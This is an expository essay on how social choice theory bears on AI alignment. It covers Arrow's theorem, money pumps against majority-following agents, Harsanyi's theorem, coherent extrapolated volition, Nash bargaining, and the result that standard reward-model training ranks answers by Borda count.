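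Mishra adapts the example to two annotators and three statements about a political party. The first annotator ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. He argues that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, which leads to an inconsistency. But statement 2 meets all these demands, and the annotators agree only that 3 is better than 1. Sen's theorem is still sound, and it applies to any system that has to produce one collective answer. It proves that rights and unanimity conflict under some combinations of preferences. Mishra goes well beyond this when he concludes that any system trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. A system that adapts to each user in private matters can avoid many such conflicts, and Mishra himself recommends models for narrower groups.

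The ban on dictators is easy to reject for some AI systems. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. A personal assistant that is only directly aligned is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, so his theorem doesn't rule it out. But systems that are only directly aligned can harm other people. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a recommendation system keeps users engaged, as its operator wants, but makes politics more polarised.

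Giving up the non-dictatorship condition would gain little for a system meant to serve many people, because the condition is already weak. Mishra observes that a rule giving all the power to two people would satisfy it.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence has the weakest support of the six premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as surprising how little anyone has said to justify it. Arrow's example was a candidate who dies after the vote, and whose place in people's rankings should not affect the choice among the survivors. But that example changes the options and keeps the preferences the same, while his condition concerns changes in preferences over a fixed set of options. Muehlhauser's version, in which a new option C must not change the ranking of A over B, is also about changing options. An AI system could satisfy this version and still violate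 Arrow's condition by running a Borda count once over a complete list of options and never recalculating when an option became available.

Arrow later argued that society can observe preferences only among options it could choose. This is a weak reason to require independence in AI training, since annotators can compare answers that a system will never give. A better argument is that rules that violate independence, such as the Borda count, tend to reward people for misreporting their preferences. This is a problem when people know how the system will use their answers.

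There are also moral reasons to violate independence. A division of fruit between two people is free of envy if neither would rather have the other's basket. Checking this requires information about how each person compares the division with one in which the baskets are swapped. The economist Marc Fleurbaey points out that independence prevents a rule from using this information when it compares the original division with a third. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend on bringing about or preventing outcomes. Removing an outcome that would not have won can change what people pay, and he thought that morally it should.

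A developer may still want protection against clones, but this does not require Arrow's full independence condition. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method both violate that condition and still protect against clones.

### More information than rankings

Arrow's framework leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another, and Muehlhauser wanted to include it. He argued that brains encode preferences as quantities with a natural unit, the number of nerve impulses per second. In a comment on his post, Wei Dai replied that even if a brain does represent preferences by particular numbers, it seems morally indefensible to combine people's preferences on that basis. Another commenter imagined someone modifying their own brain to multiply all these numbers by 100. This would give them far more weight in any collective decision without changing the decisions they made for themselves.

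Economists usually measure strength of preference through gambles, following a theory by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone is indifferent between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B's utility is halfway between those of A and C. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so these utilities can be used to compare one person's preferences with each other, but not to tell whether that person cares more than somebody else. Sen proved that cardinal utilities of this kind are not enough to escape an impossibility result, and that they must also be comparable between people.

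*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) relies on a related result. In *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, Schmeidler and Kalai (1977) gave both individuals and society von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They proved that Arrow's impossibility holds in this setting if the aggregation is also continuous, but not without this assumption. Continuity here means roughly that small changes in people's utilities never make the collective utilities jump. The post suggests that an AI might escape the impossibility by modelling each person's preferences without a continuity axiom, but this misplaces the assumption, which concerns how the rule combines people's utilities.

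Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if the AI simply added up everyone's utilities. Two other commenters, Nisan and Qiaochu Yuan, traced the difficulty to the choice of scale. Suppose a rule gives each person's favourite option 10 points and their least favourite 0, places the rest in between according to their utilities, and adds up the points. The table shows the points for two people, first with four options and then without D:

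| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | 17 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 1, without D | 10 | 5 | 0 | |
| Person 2, without D | 7 | 10 | 0 | |
| **Total, without D** | 17 | 15 | 0 | |

Removing D from the list changes the winner from B to A, even though neither person has changed their mind about A, B or C. The removal stretches Person 1's scale, so the gap between A and B grows from 2 points to 5. The rule therefore violates the version of independence that Schmeidler and Kalai use, which applies to strengths of preference as well as rankings.

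Permanently fixing each person's scale removes the problem, and Yudkowsky assumed fixed scales in his question. In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Qiaochu Yuan explained that the 1977 theorem does not cover this case, and its anonymous author conceded the point. Yuan also thought Arrow less relevant to CEV than a theorem by John Harsanyi that derives a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about choice under risk. But someone has to choose the scales, and another commenter, gwern, warned that people would have an incentive to become "utility monsters", whose enormous utilities outweigh everyone else's.

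One way to justify the scales is to use people's judgments about what it would be like to live another person's life with that person's tastes. Philosophers call these extended preferences. People can differ in their extended preferences, so these need to be aggregated too. *Aggregating extended preferences* shows that aggregating them leads to a problem related to Arrow's, and recommends aggregation rules that violate independence.

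Grades are a simpler alternative. Suppose an odd number of annotators each call every answer good, acceptable or poor, and a rule ranks answers by their median grade. An answer's median depends only on its own grades, so the ranking of two answers doesn't depend on any others, and the rule satisfies versions of all Arrow's conditions adapted to grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover grading. The method depends on annotators using the grades in the same way. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if their standards may differ greatly, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result holds.

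### Why an agent needs a consistent ranking

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for expecting a society to be consistent in the way we expect an individual to be. An election only has to produce a winner, but Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's applies even to rules that return a single winner, or just a set of acceptable options. Keeping strict preferences consistent while letting ties behave as they did in the example with two voters does not help much either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the only additional rules this allows give power to an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when all its members agree and in which each member has a veto.

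Buchanan's objection is also less persuasive for an AI agent, which does act as an individual. It makes one choice after another on behalf of the same people, and a cycle in its objective can cost them something. Suppose an agent serving the twelve people holds b and follows the majority whenever someone offers it a swap for a small fee:

1. Nine of the twelve prefer a to b, so it pays to swap b for a.
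2. Eight prefer c to a, so it pays to swap a for c.
3. Seven prefer b to c, so it pays to swap c for b.

The agent has b again but has paid three fees. Philosophers call this a money pump. The fees must be small enough not to change anyone's vote, but all twelve people would rather have kept b and the money. By following the majority at every step, the agent has acted against a unanimous preference.

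*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* calls this vulnerability an existential risk. That is an exaggeration if the only danger is a trader who offers the right swaps in the right order, but an agent could also waste effort without a trader. For example, it could spend hours rewriting a shared document from version b to a, from a to c, and from c back to b.

A voting rule can stop the pump by ranking all three options together. Ranked pairs puts c first, a second and b third, so an agent that kept to this ranking would make the first two swaps and refuse the third. But this fails if the agent reapplies the rule to each pair of options it is offered. With only two options, every Condorcet method reduces to a majority vote, as does the Borda count, and the pump starts again. To refuse to swap c for b, the agent has to consider people's views of a, even though a is not on offer. Whenever majorities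 form a cycle, the agent must give up either independence or consistency, or stop following the majority on some pairs.

### What it costs to stop the pump another way

The agent could choose at random, but it would have to draw one of a, b and c once and keep the result. If it instead tossed a coin at every offer to decide whether to swap, it would still pay about half the fees. Choosing at random also means giving up Muehlhauser's requirement that an AI always decide the same way, and a majority will still prefer another option to the one drawn.

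Eckersley sees an advantage in choosing at random among well-supported actions, because this doesn't systematically disadvantage any one principle. He also proves a lower limit on an uncertain agent's risk of error when its comparisons form a cycle. Suppose the agent assigns each possible ranking a probability of being the right one. Every ranking of a, b and c contradicts at least one of "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". The three claims' probabilities of being wrong therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n options, the limit is 1/n.

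An agent can also stop the pump by remembering what it has given up and refusing to pay to get it back. Starting from b, it swaps b for a and a for c, and then stops. But the outcome now depends on where the agent starts. If it starts from c it ends with a, and if it starts from a it ends with b. In the last case it refuses to return to a, although nine of the twelve people prefer a to b. Two agents could serve the same people with the same preferences and settle on different options because they started from different ones. A system that runs in many copies would also have to share its record of past swaps among them.

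Korinek and Balwit propose a more cautious approach. They accept that a complete set of social preferences is generally out of reach, and want AI systems to follow the incomplete set that does exist. People who disagree about many things may still agree that saving lives is good. A system is socially aligned in this sense if it never contradicts a comparison on which society generally agrees. Where society is divided, the system has no instruction. Sometimes people agree that the operator should be free to choose, for example in designing a new product. In other cases any choice will be contentious, and Korinek and Balwit leave the conflict for politics and regulation to settle.

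How much guidance this gives the agent depends on the level of agreement required. The twelve people are not unanimous about any pair, so requiring unanimity would give the agent no guidance. A three-quarters threshold ranks a over b, a two-thirds threshold also ranks c over a, and any threshold below 58% brings back the whole cycle. Korinek and Balwit suggest near-universal agreement as one possible standard, but even this can produce cycles when there are many options. Each person's ranking must contradict at least one step of any cycle, but with ten options, a different tenth of the people might object to each step, leaving every step with 90% support. A trader could money-pump an agent that acted on 90% majorities as easily as one that followed simple majorities.

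Eckersley proves that an agent must leave at least two comparisons in a cycle undecided. If the agent accepts c over a and a over b, it must also accept c over b to be consistent, even though seven of the twelve people prefer b. Suppose it instead accepts only a over b, the largest majority, and leaves the other two comparisons undecided. If it treats undecided comparisons as permission to swap, it can go from a to c and then from c to b, and end with an option that nine of the twelve like less than a.

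The agent can prevent this by staying where it is unless it has a clear instruction to move. But this favours whatever is already in place, even when a large majority wants a change and falls just short of the threshold. The bias grows with the number of people served because, as Korinek and Balwit point out, larger groups tend to agree on less. Eckersley suggests that an uncertain agent might ask for human supervision instead, though he admits that none of the available strategies is ideal. Whoever answers the agent's questions would then decide the matters on which people disagree.

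## Adding up utilities or bargaining instead of counting majorities

Nobody can money-pump an agent that gives each option a fixed number and prefers the higher one, because its preferences can't form a cycle. An obvious way to get such numbers is to add up how much each person values each option. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe this as the most commonly accepted way to combine conflicting values in AI development, philosophy and decision theory. They add that it looks neutral between moral theories but isn't. An often-ignored rival is contractualism, which is based on finding a compromise that people could agree to.

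### What identical ballots leave out

Take again the five people of whom three rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. Two quite different sets of utilities fit those rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** each of the three | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| each of the two | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| total | 3 | 4.7 | 1 |
| **Case 2:** each of the three | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| each of the two | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
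| total | 3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

In case 1 the three hardly mind getting B instead of A, so B has the highest total. In case 2 they mind a lot, so A has the highest total. The ballots are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only ballots can treat them differently. In both cases, Condorcet methods elect A and the Borda count elects B. The Borda count in effect assumes that everyone's middle option is worth 0.5, which would give totals of 3, 3.5 and 1, exactly half the Borda scores.

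### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding in 1955. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises:

1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for the group, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that some set of numbers for the outcomes ranks every lottery by its probability-weighted average.
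2. Each person's own ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities,

overall value of x = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where u₁ is the first person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and every weight a is positive.

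The proof depends on mixing lotteries. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, premise 3 makes them equally good overall, so the overall value depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of its values under the two, and so is the overall value, by premise 1. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. A function that preserves all these averages must be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

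Suppose, for example, that outcome P gives one person a utility of 1 and another person 0, while Q gives them 0 and 1. Let the overall value be 3 for P, 1 for Q, and 0 for an outcome that gives both people 0. A coin toss between P and Q then has an overall value of 2 and gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. Any outcome that gives both of them 0.5 for certain is exactly as good for each as the coin toss, so its overall value must also be 2. This is the sum of their utilities with a weight of 3 for the first person and 1 for the second.

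The premises allow this unequal treatment, so Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, describes the rules Harsanyi derived as "weighted utilitarian", and Greaves accepts the point. Changing the units of people's utilities can always remove the weights, but the choice of units then determines how much each person counts. In case 2 above, doubling the two people's utilities raises B's total to 4.3 and C's to 3.6, both above A's 3, even though the doubling wouldn't change any choice either person makes.

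Some critics reject the premises. If P and Q are equally good overall, premise 1 implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving the benefit to the first person. The economist Peter Diamond questioned in 1967 whether a ranking for a whole society should obey this premise, and anyone who thinks people deserve a fair chance has reason to agree. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont object to premise 3. They argue that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference.

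In Harsanyi's second argument, an impartial observer ranks societies without knowing which person in them they will be. If the observer has an equal chance of being each person and maximises expected utility, they will choose the society with the highest total utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that a person in this position would choose the society whose worst-off members do best. Harsanyi's conclusion, unlike Rawls's, follows from standard decision theory, but the observer still has to compare life as one person with life as another, which again raises the question of how to measure different people's utilities in the same units.

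### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism, and Weymark later made the objection formal. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that describe how people rank gambles. Suppose a cautious person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being, so that outcomes with well-being of 0, 25 and 100 have utilities of 0, 5 and 10. This person is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two. Now suppose there are two such people, and one option gives them well-being of 100 and 0 while another gives them 36 each. The unequal option has more total well-being, by 100 to 72, but the equal option has more total utility, by 12 to 10. Ranking these options by total utility gives extra weight to the worse off, which utilitarianism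 does not do.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would have people choose policies by exactly the utilitarian formula but refuse to call it utilitarian, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse tried to answer Sen with measurement theory. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds their proposal insufficient as a normative argument.

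Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about words. She tentatively holds that early utilitarians such as Bentham had no exact scale in mind when they spoke of happiness or well-being. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to supply one and ask whether utilitarianism was true on that scale. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's critique without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

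For someone designing an AI system, where the numbers come from matters more than what they are called. If the system infers utilities from how people choose among risks, Harsanyi's theorem is a reason to add them. If it uses satisfaction ratings or measurements of mood, adding them needs a different justification.

### Putting different people on one scale

Arrow refused to compare people's utilities. Sen replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that rankings may be enough for a voting method but not for a planner who has to judge which outcomes are better for a society. An AI system that pursues an objective on other people's behalf is more like the planner.

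Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, splits the comparison of people's utilities into two choices for each person, a zero point and a scaling factor. Adding up utilities requires only the scaling factors, because moving someone's zero changes every option's total by the same amount. Maximising the utility of the worst-off person requires both.

The totals for cases 1 and 2 set everyone's favourite option to 1 and least favourite to 0, so they share the weakness that removing an option can change the winner. Newberry and Ord discuss the same method as a way to give each moral theory an equal say when combining theories, and report that Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend equalising the variance instead. Variance measures how widely a person's utilities are spread around their average. Suppose one person likes nine options out of ten and dislikes the last, while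 another likes five and dislikes five. With best and worst set to 1 and 0, the gap between a liked and a disliked option is the same for both people. With equal variance, the gap is five thirds as large for the person with one dislike, so their objection to that option counts for more.

Other proposals look for a common external unit, such as matter or money. In the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky imagined dividing the gains from a trade with an AI that wants only paperclips. He would resent a scale on which the AI gained a star's worth of paperclips each time he gained one small, flourishing being. He suggested the scale might depend on how much matter the trade affects for each side. Money is a more familiar unit, but a payment that means a great deal to a poor person may mean nothing to a rich one.

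A badly chosen scale creates utility monsters. Garrabrant's example is a Cookie Monster who gets a "bazillion" units of utility from each cookie, so a system maximising total utility would spend nearly everything on cookies. If the system instead maximises the utility of the worst-off person, the monster is Oscar the Grouch, who hates everything and gets only a bazillionth of a unit even in the best possible world. Everyone else can easily have more than that, so Oscar is always the worst off and the system devotes almost all its resources to him.

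Giving everyone's utilities the same range or variance stops Cookie Monster from dominating the total, but it also ignores people who have more at stake. Under equal ranges, someone choosing between agony and relief would have those options scored 0 and 1, just like someone choosing between two colours of paint. An AI system may also be unable to learn such differences reliably, since people who knew that intensity counted would have a reason to exaggerate.

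### Strong minorities in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), takes the strength of people's preferences into account but gives no formula for doing so. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it, the AI would work out what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. Where they would still disagree, it should mostly leave things alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

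Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that agreement in this sense "is not a simple question of a majority vote". A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Agreement grows with the number of people who share a wish, how strongly they feel and how settled their philosophy is. It shrinks with opposition, though less if the opposition is "muddled", his word for wishes that contradict themselves. Arbital applies this to animals, arguing that few people in a world with such an AI would gain much from hurting them, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

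Yudkowsky also made it easier to stop the AI than to direct it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thought this might be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but was probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist. A plain sum of utilities lacks this asymmetry, because preventing a loss of 10 counts as much as producing a gain of 10.

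Comparing 60% with 10% makes sense only if one person's strong preference and another's weak one can be measured on the same scale. Extrapolation may reveal what each person really wants, but it does not determine how much weight each person's wants should get against somebody else's. Yudkowsky called his measures ad hoc and expected better principles to replace them.

### A parliament and its fallback

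Arbital refers to the parliament of moral theories, a method that avoids comparing people directly. Nick Bostrom described it in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, and Newberry and Ord later developed it. In Bostrom's version, the delegates bargain and then vote. They act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. This pretence stops a party with 51% from ignoring everyone else. For CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories.

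Suppose 90 delegates and 10 delegates disagree about two issues. The 90 value getting their way at 1 on the first issue and 10 on the second, while the 10 value it at 100 and 1. If each side believes its chance of winning a vote equals its share of the delegates, then without a deal the 90 expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9 and the 10 expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1. If the 10 give up the second issue in return for the first, the 90 get 10 and the 10 get 100. Both sides gain without having to compare their utilities with each other's. If the delegates knew that the majority would win every vote, the 90 would refuse to trade and take both issues.

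Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, found a serious flaw in this. Delegates who cannot reach a deal expect a random draw, in effect with one person's wishes deciding everything. This gives great power to anyone who wants to harm others. Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note on Arbital's page, where he gave a short version of the arithmetic. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want hell for everyone but themselves, and for the other 99% hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Let heaven be worth 1, nothing 0 and hell −100. If a random person became dictator, each of the 99% could expect

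0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

Since this is worse than nothing, the 99% would rather let the 1% have the entire future, as long as the 99% got nothing instead of hell. If hell is k times as bad as heaven is good, any group with a share above 1/(k + 1) can get the entire future this way, so a worse hell lets a smaller group do it.

In Cederborg's own thought experiment, the majority also ends up in torment. A few fanatics believe that all heretics deserve the greatest possible punishment, but would prefer a certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the greatest. If the fanatics are 1% and the greatest punishment is worth −10,000, the heretics' delegates expect 0.99 − 100 = −99.01 without a deal, so they would vote for a certain punishment worth −99. Under Bostrom's rule the fanatics could never have won the vote on their own, so the delegates would be accepting this punishment to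 avoid a risk that they had been instructed to assume but that didn't exist.

Dropping the pretence would not be enough because, as Cederborg says, any solid majority could then do anything it liked to everyone else. He proposes instead that the AI count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. This removes the fanatics' threat, but it could also exclude a wish to keep a violent man in prison, since he might well not approve. The rule would need some way to distinguish this wish from the fanatics' demand for punishment, perhaps by counting only his potential victims' preferences about their own safety.

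Cederborg concludes more broadly that any AI that does what a group wants is extremely dangerous to the individuals in it, because no individual has meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. The parliament example doesn't establish this for every such design. An AI could serve a group and still guarantee each member some protection, although Cederborg would no longer call it a group AI.

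### Nash bargaining

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formal solution to bargaining problems that makes the fallback explicit. Write d₁ for what the first person gets if there is no agreement, d₂ for what the second gets, and so on. Among the options that leave nobody below their fallback, including lotteries, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

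Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 10, including the utility of their fallback, makes every product of people's gains over their fallbacks 10 times as large, so the winner stays the same. Nash's solution therefore doesn't need a common scale for utilities, and nobody gains an advantage by scaling theirs up.

In case 2 above, adding up utilities selects A. Suppose that without an agreement everyone would get something as bad as their least favourite option, so each fallback is 0. Choosing A for certain gives the two people 0 and makes the product 0. The product is highest for a lottery with a 5/9 chance of A and a 4/9 chance of B, which gives each of the three an expected 0.6 and each of the two about 0.44. Other fallbacks produce very different answers:

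| Without an agreement | Nash bargaining solution |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets 0 | A with probability 56%, B with 44% |
| C happens | A with probability 2%, B with 98% |
| B happens | B |
| A happens | A |

If C is the fallback, the two people already have 0.9 and will accept only a deal that gives them more, while the three have 0 and need a deal badly. If A or B is already in place, any change would make somebody worse off. Bargaining therefore shifts the difficulty of comparing people to the choice of fallback, which Garrabrant thinks is the easier question. He suggests looking for a default world in which everyone could do better at once.

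Garrabrant derives Nash's solution in another way. He imagines someone who doesn't know which person they will be and who maximises the expected logarithm of expected utility, measured from the fallback. This is the same as maximising a geometric average, in which utilities are multiplied instead of added and each person's weight is the probability of being them. He then shows that if everyone can do better than the fallback at once, the utilities can always be scaled so that the same choice gives both the highest total and the best result for the worst-off person.

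Case 2 illustrates the result. Dividing each of the three people's utilities by 0.6 and each of the two people's by 4/9 makes the lottery give everybody 1. On the new scale, A's total is 5, B's is 0.5 + 4.5 = 5, and C's is 4.05. No option or lottery has a total above 5, so nobody can rise above 1 unless somebody falls below it. The proof works because the logarithm rises at the same rate as utility when utility is 1, so if no small change increases the total of the logarithms, none increases the total of the utilities. After Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments whether the solution was unique, Garrabrant limited the uniqueness claim to cases where everyone also ends up with equal utility.

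Here the lottery between A and B is better than either result, which conflicts with Harsanyi's first premise because under expected utility theory a lottery can never be better than both of its possible results. Supporters of bargaining can reply that the lottery, like Diamond's coin toss, gives everyone a fair chance. The agent would have to keep the first result it drew, as with a random choice in a majority cycle.

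Nash's solution has a drawback when some people really do care more than others. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide a set of tokens that are worth different amounts to them. Nash's solution splits the tokens, but both would do better if Bob took all of them and paid Alice. According to the post, the mistake is to leave such payments out of the list of options. Side payments only help when people have something to pay with and somebody can enforce the deal.

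### Two kinds of minority

The methods differ most when a small group has strong wishes. Suppose an AI system serves 100 people, whose utilities are measured on a common scale, and can carry out either of two proposals. Under the first, 90 people gain 1 each and the other 10 lose 20 each. The second lets the 10 harm the 90, so that each of the 10 gains 20 and each of the 90 loses 1.

| Method | 90 gain 1, 10 lose 20 | 10 gain 20 by harming 90, who lose 1 |
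|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | Accepts, 90 to 10 | Rejects, 90 to 10 |
| Adding up utilities | Rejects, 90 − 200 = −110 | Accepts, 200 − 90 = 110 |
| Nash bargaining, fallback of no change | Rejects unless the 90 compensate the 10 | Rejects unless the 10 compensate the 90 |

Under majority rule, 90 people can outvote 10 no matter how much the 10 stand to lose. Adding up utilities protects the 10 when their loss is larger than the total gain to the 90, but it also lets the 10 harm the 90 if they enjoy it enough. A designer could refuse to count enjoyment of other people's suffering, but would then have to decide which preferences are acceptable before adding them up.

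If the fallback is no change, bargaining blocks both proposals. If the fallback is a random dictator, the 90 people would each face a 10% chance of the harm. Each would give up as much as 0.1 units of utility to avoid that risk if the harm reduced each person's utility by 1, or as much as 10 if it reduced it by 100. Yudkowsky's preference for caution would probably lead an AI to reject both proposals too, since each involves doing something to people who object.

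Using the status quo as the fallback also gives a veto to someone who would lose only a little, and it works only if the status quo is acceptable to begin with. If the 10 were already harming the 90 when the system started, the 90 would have to offer the 10 something to stop.

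## The voting rule implicit in reward learning

Developers who fit a reward model choose a loss function to minimise, but they rarely decide whether to combine preferences by counting majorities, adding up utilities or bargaining. When annotators disagree, minimising the usual loss ranks the answers by Borda count. This is a theorem, but it requires conditions that no real training run fully meets.

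### From the loss to the Borda count

Take several answers to one request. Write p(x, y) for the share of people who prefer answer x to answer y, and r(x) for the reward that the model gives x. Let σ be the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−t)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted share of people who prefer x to y is σ(r(x) − r(y)). The loss for this pair is

−p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x)),

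and the total loss is the sum over all pairs. It is large when the model gives a low probability to picks that people often make.

To find the minimum, differentiate. The derivative of the pair's loss with respect to r(x) simplifies to

σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y),

which is the predicted share minus the actual share. At the minimum, these errors cancel out over all the rivals of x, so

sum over rivals y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over rivals y of p(x, y).

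The right-hand side adds up the share of people who prefer x in each of its head-to-head contests, so it equals x's Borda score divided by the number of people. The fitted model matches this total for every answer, even though its predictions for the individual contests can all be wrong.

The last step is to show that a higher total means a higher reward. Adding ½ to both sides accounts for comparing x with itself, since σ(0) = ½. The left-hand side is then the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all answers y, where t is the reward of x. This sum is the same function of t for every answer, and every term rises with t, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

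In the five-person example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. A's average share of the vote against its two rivals is 0.6, B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.2. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set C's to 0. The fitted rewards are about 1.55 for B and 1.24 for A, which puts A, the Condorcet winner, second.

| Contest | Actual share for the first answer | Predicted share |
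|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's two shares add up to 1.2 in both columns, as the equation requires. But the model predicts that most people prefer B to A, although most actually prefer A to B. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same profile, with colours instead of answers, in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* and find the result counterintuitive.

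Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the Borda result to RLHF. The loss in the derivation may have no minimum. If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, raising its reward always lowers the loss. To fix this, they add a small penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) times the sum of their squares, and prove that the ranking still follows the Borda count.

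The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a model that can give each answer any reward regardless of the others. In real training, comparisons are sparse, and changing a parameter to raise one answer's reward changes the rewards of many others. Halpern and colleagues explain that if developers compare some answers more often than others, the relevant Borda score is an answer's chance of beating another drawn from those the developers sampled.

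Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility for an option was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the comparisons came from people who valued the option at twice its number, and half from people who valued it at zero. Average utility therefore keeps rising through 0.8, but the Borda score, measured as an average win rate, falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at that point. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score. This confirms the theorem for a simple case with plentiful data, but a chatbot's reward model has to learn much more and has far fewer comparisons to learn from.

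### What the Borda count rewards

An answer can win a Borda count without being many people's favourite, as long as everybody ranks it reasonably high. Halpern and colleagues repeat a standard criticism that this favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. An and Du suggest that it may help explain why chatbots can feel like "the safe average", which people might otherwise attribute to safety training. The explanation is plausible, but blandness alone is weak evidence for it, because several stages of training could make chatbots bland.

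The Borda count doesn't reliably protect minorities either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the reward model learns to give that information a lower score, even though the few who need the grant lose far more than the others gain.

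They also give a formula that shows how the Borda score loses strength of preference. An answer's Borda score is its average percentile across people's individual rankings. A person who finds an answer disastrous and a person who merely likes it least both contribute a percentile near zero. If people's utilities differ from the average only by random noise of the same kind for every answer, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Otherwise the two can differ, and no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

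When developers train a system on the fitted rewards, they also penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose the system originally gave A, B and C equally often. With β = 1, it gives B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With β = 10, it gives B 95% of the time and A less than 5%, even though three people in five prefer A. A reward gap of 0.3 is enough to make A nearly disappear.

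### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

The outcome changes if the developers settle each comparison by majority vote before they fit the model. Every share p(x, y) above one half becomes 1 and every share below it becomes 0. The same derivation applies, with the penalty on large rewards, but an answer's total is now the number of contests it wins, so the ranking follows Copeland's rule. In the five-person example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A, the Condorcet winner, comes first.

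In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that reward learning from majority labels gives the Condorcet winner the highest reward when there is one. They add that this procedure is the same as standard RLHF in many public datasets and in the labelling of modern language models. Halpern and colleagues likewise report that many prominent systems reduce annotators' votes to majority labels and treat the rest as noise.

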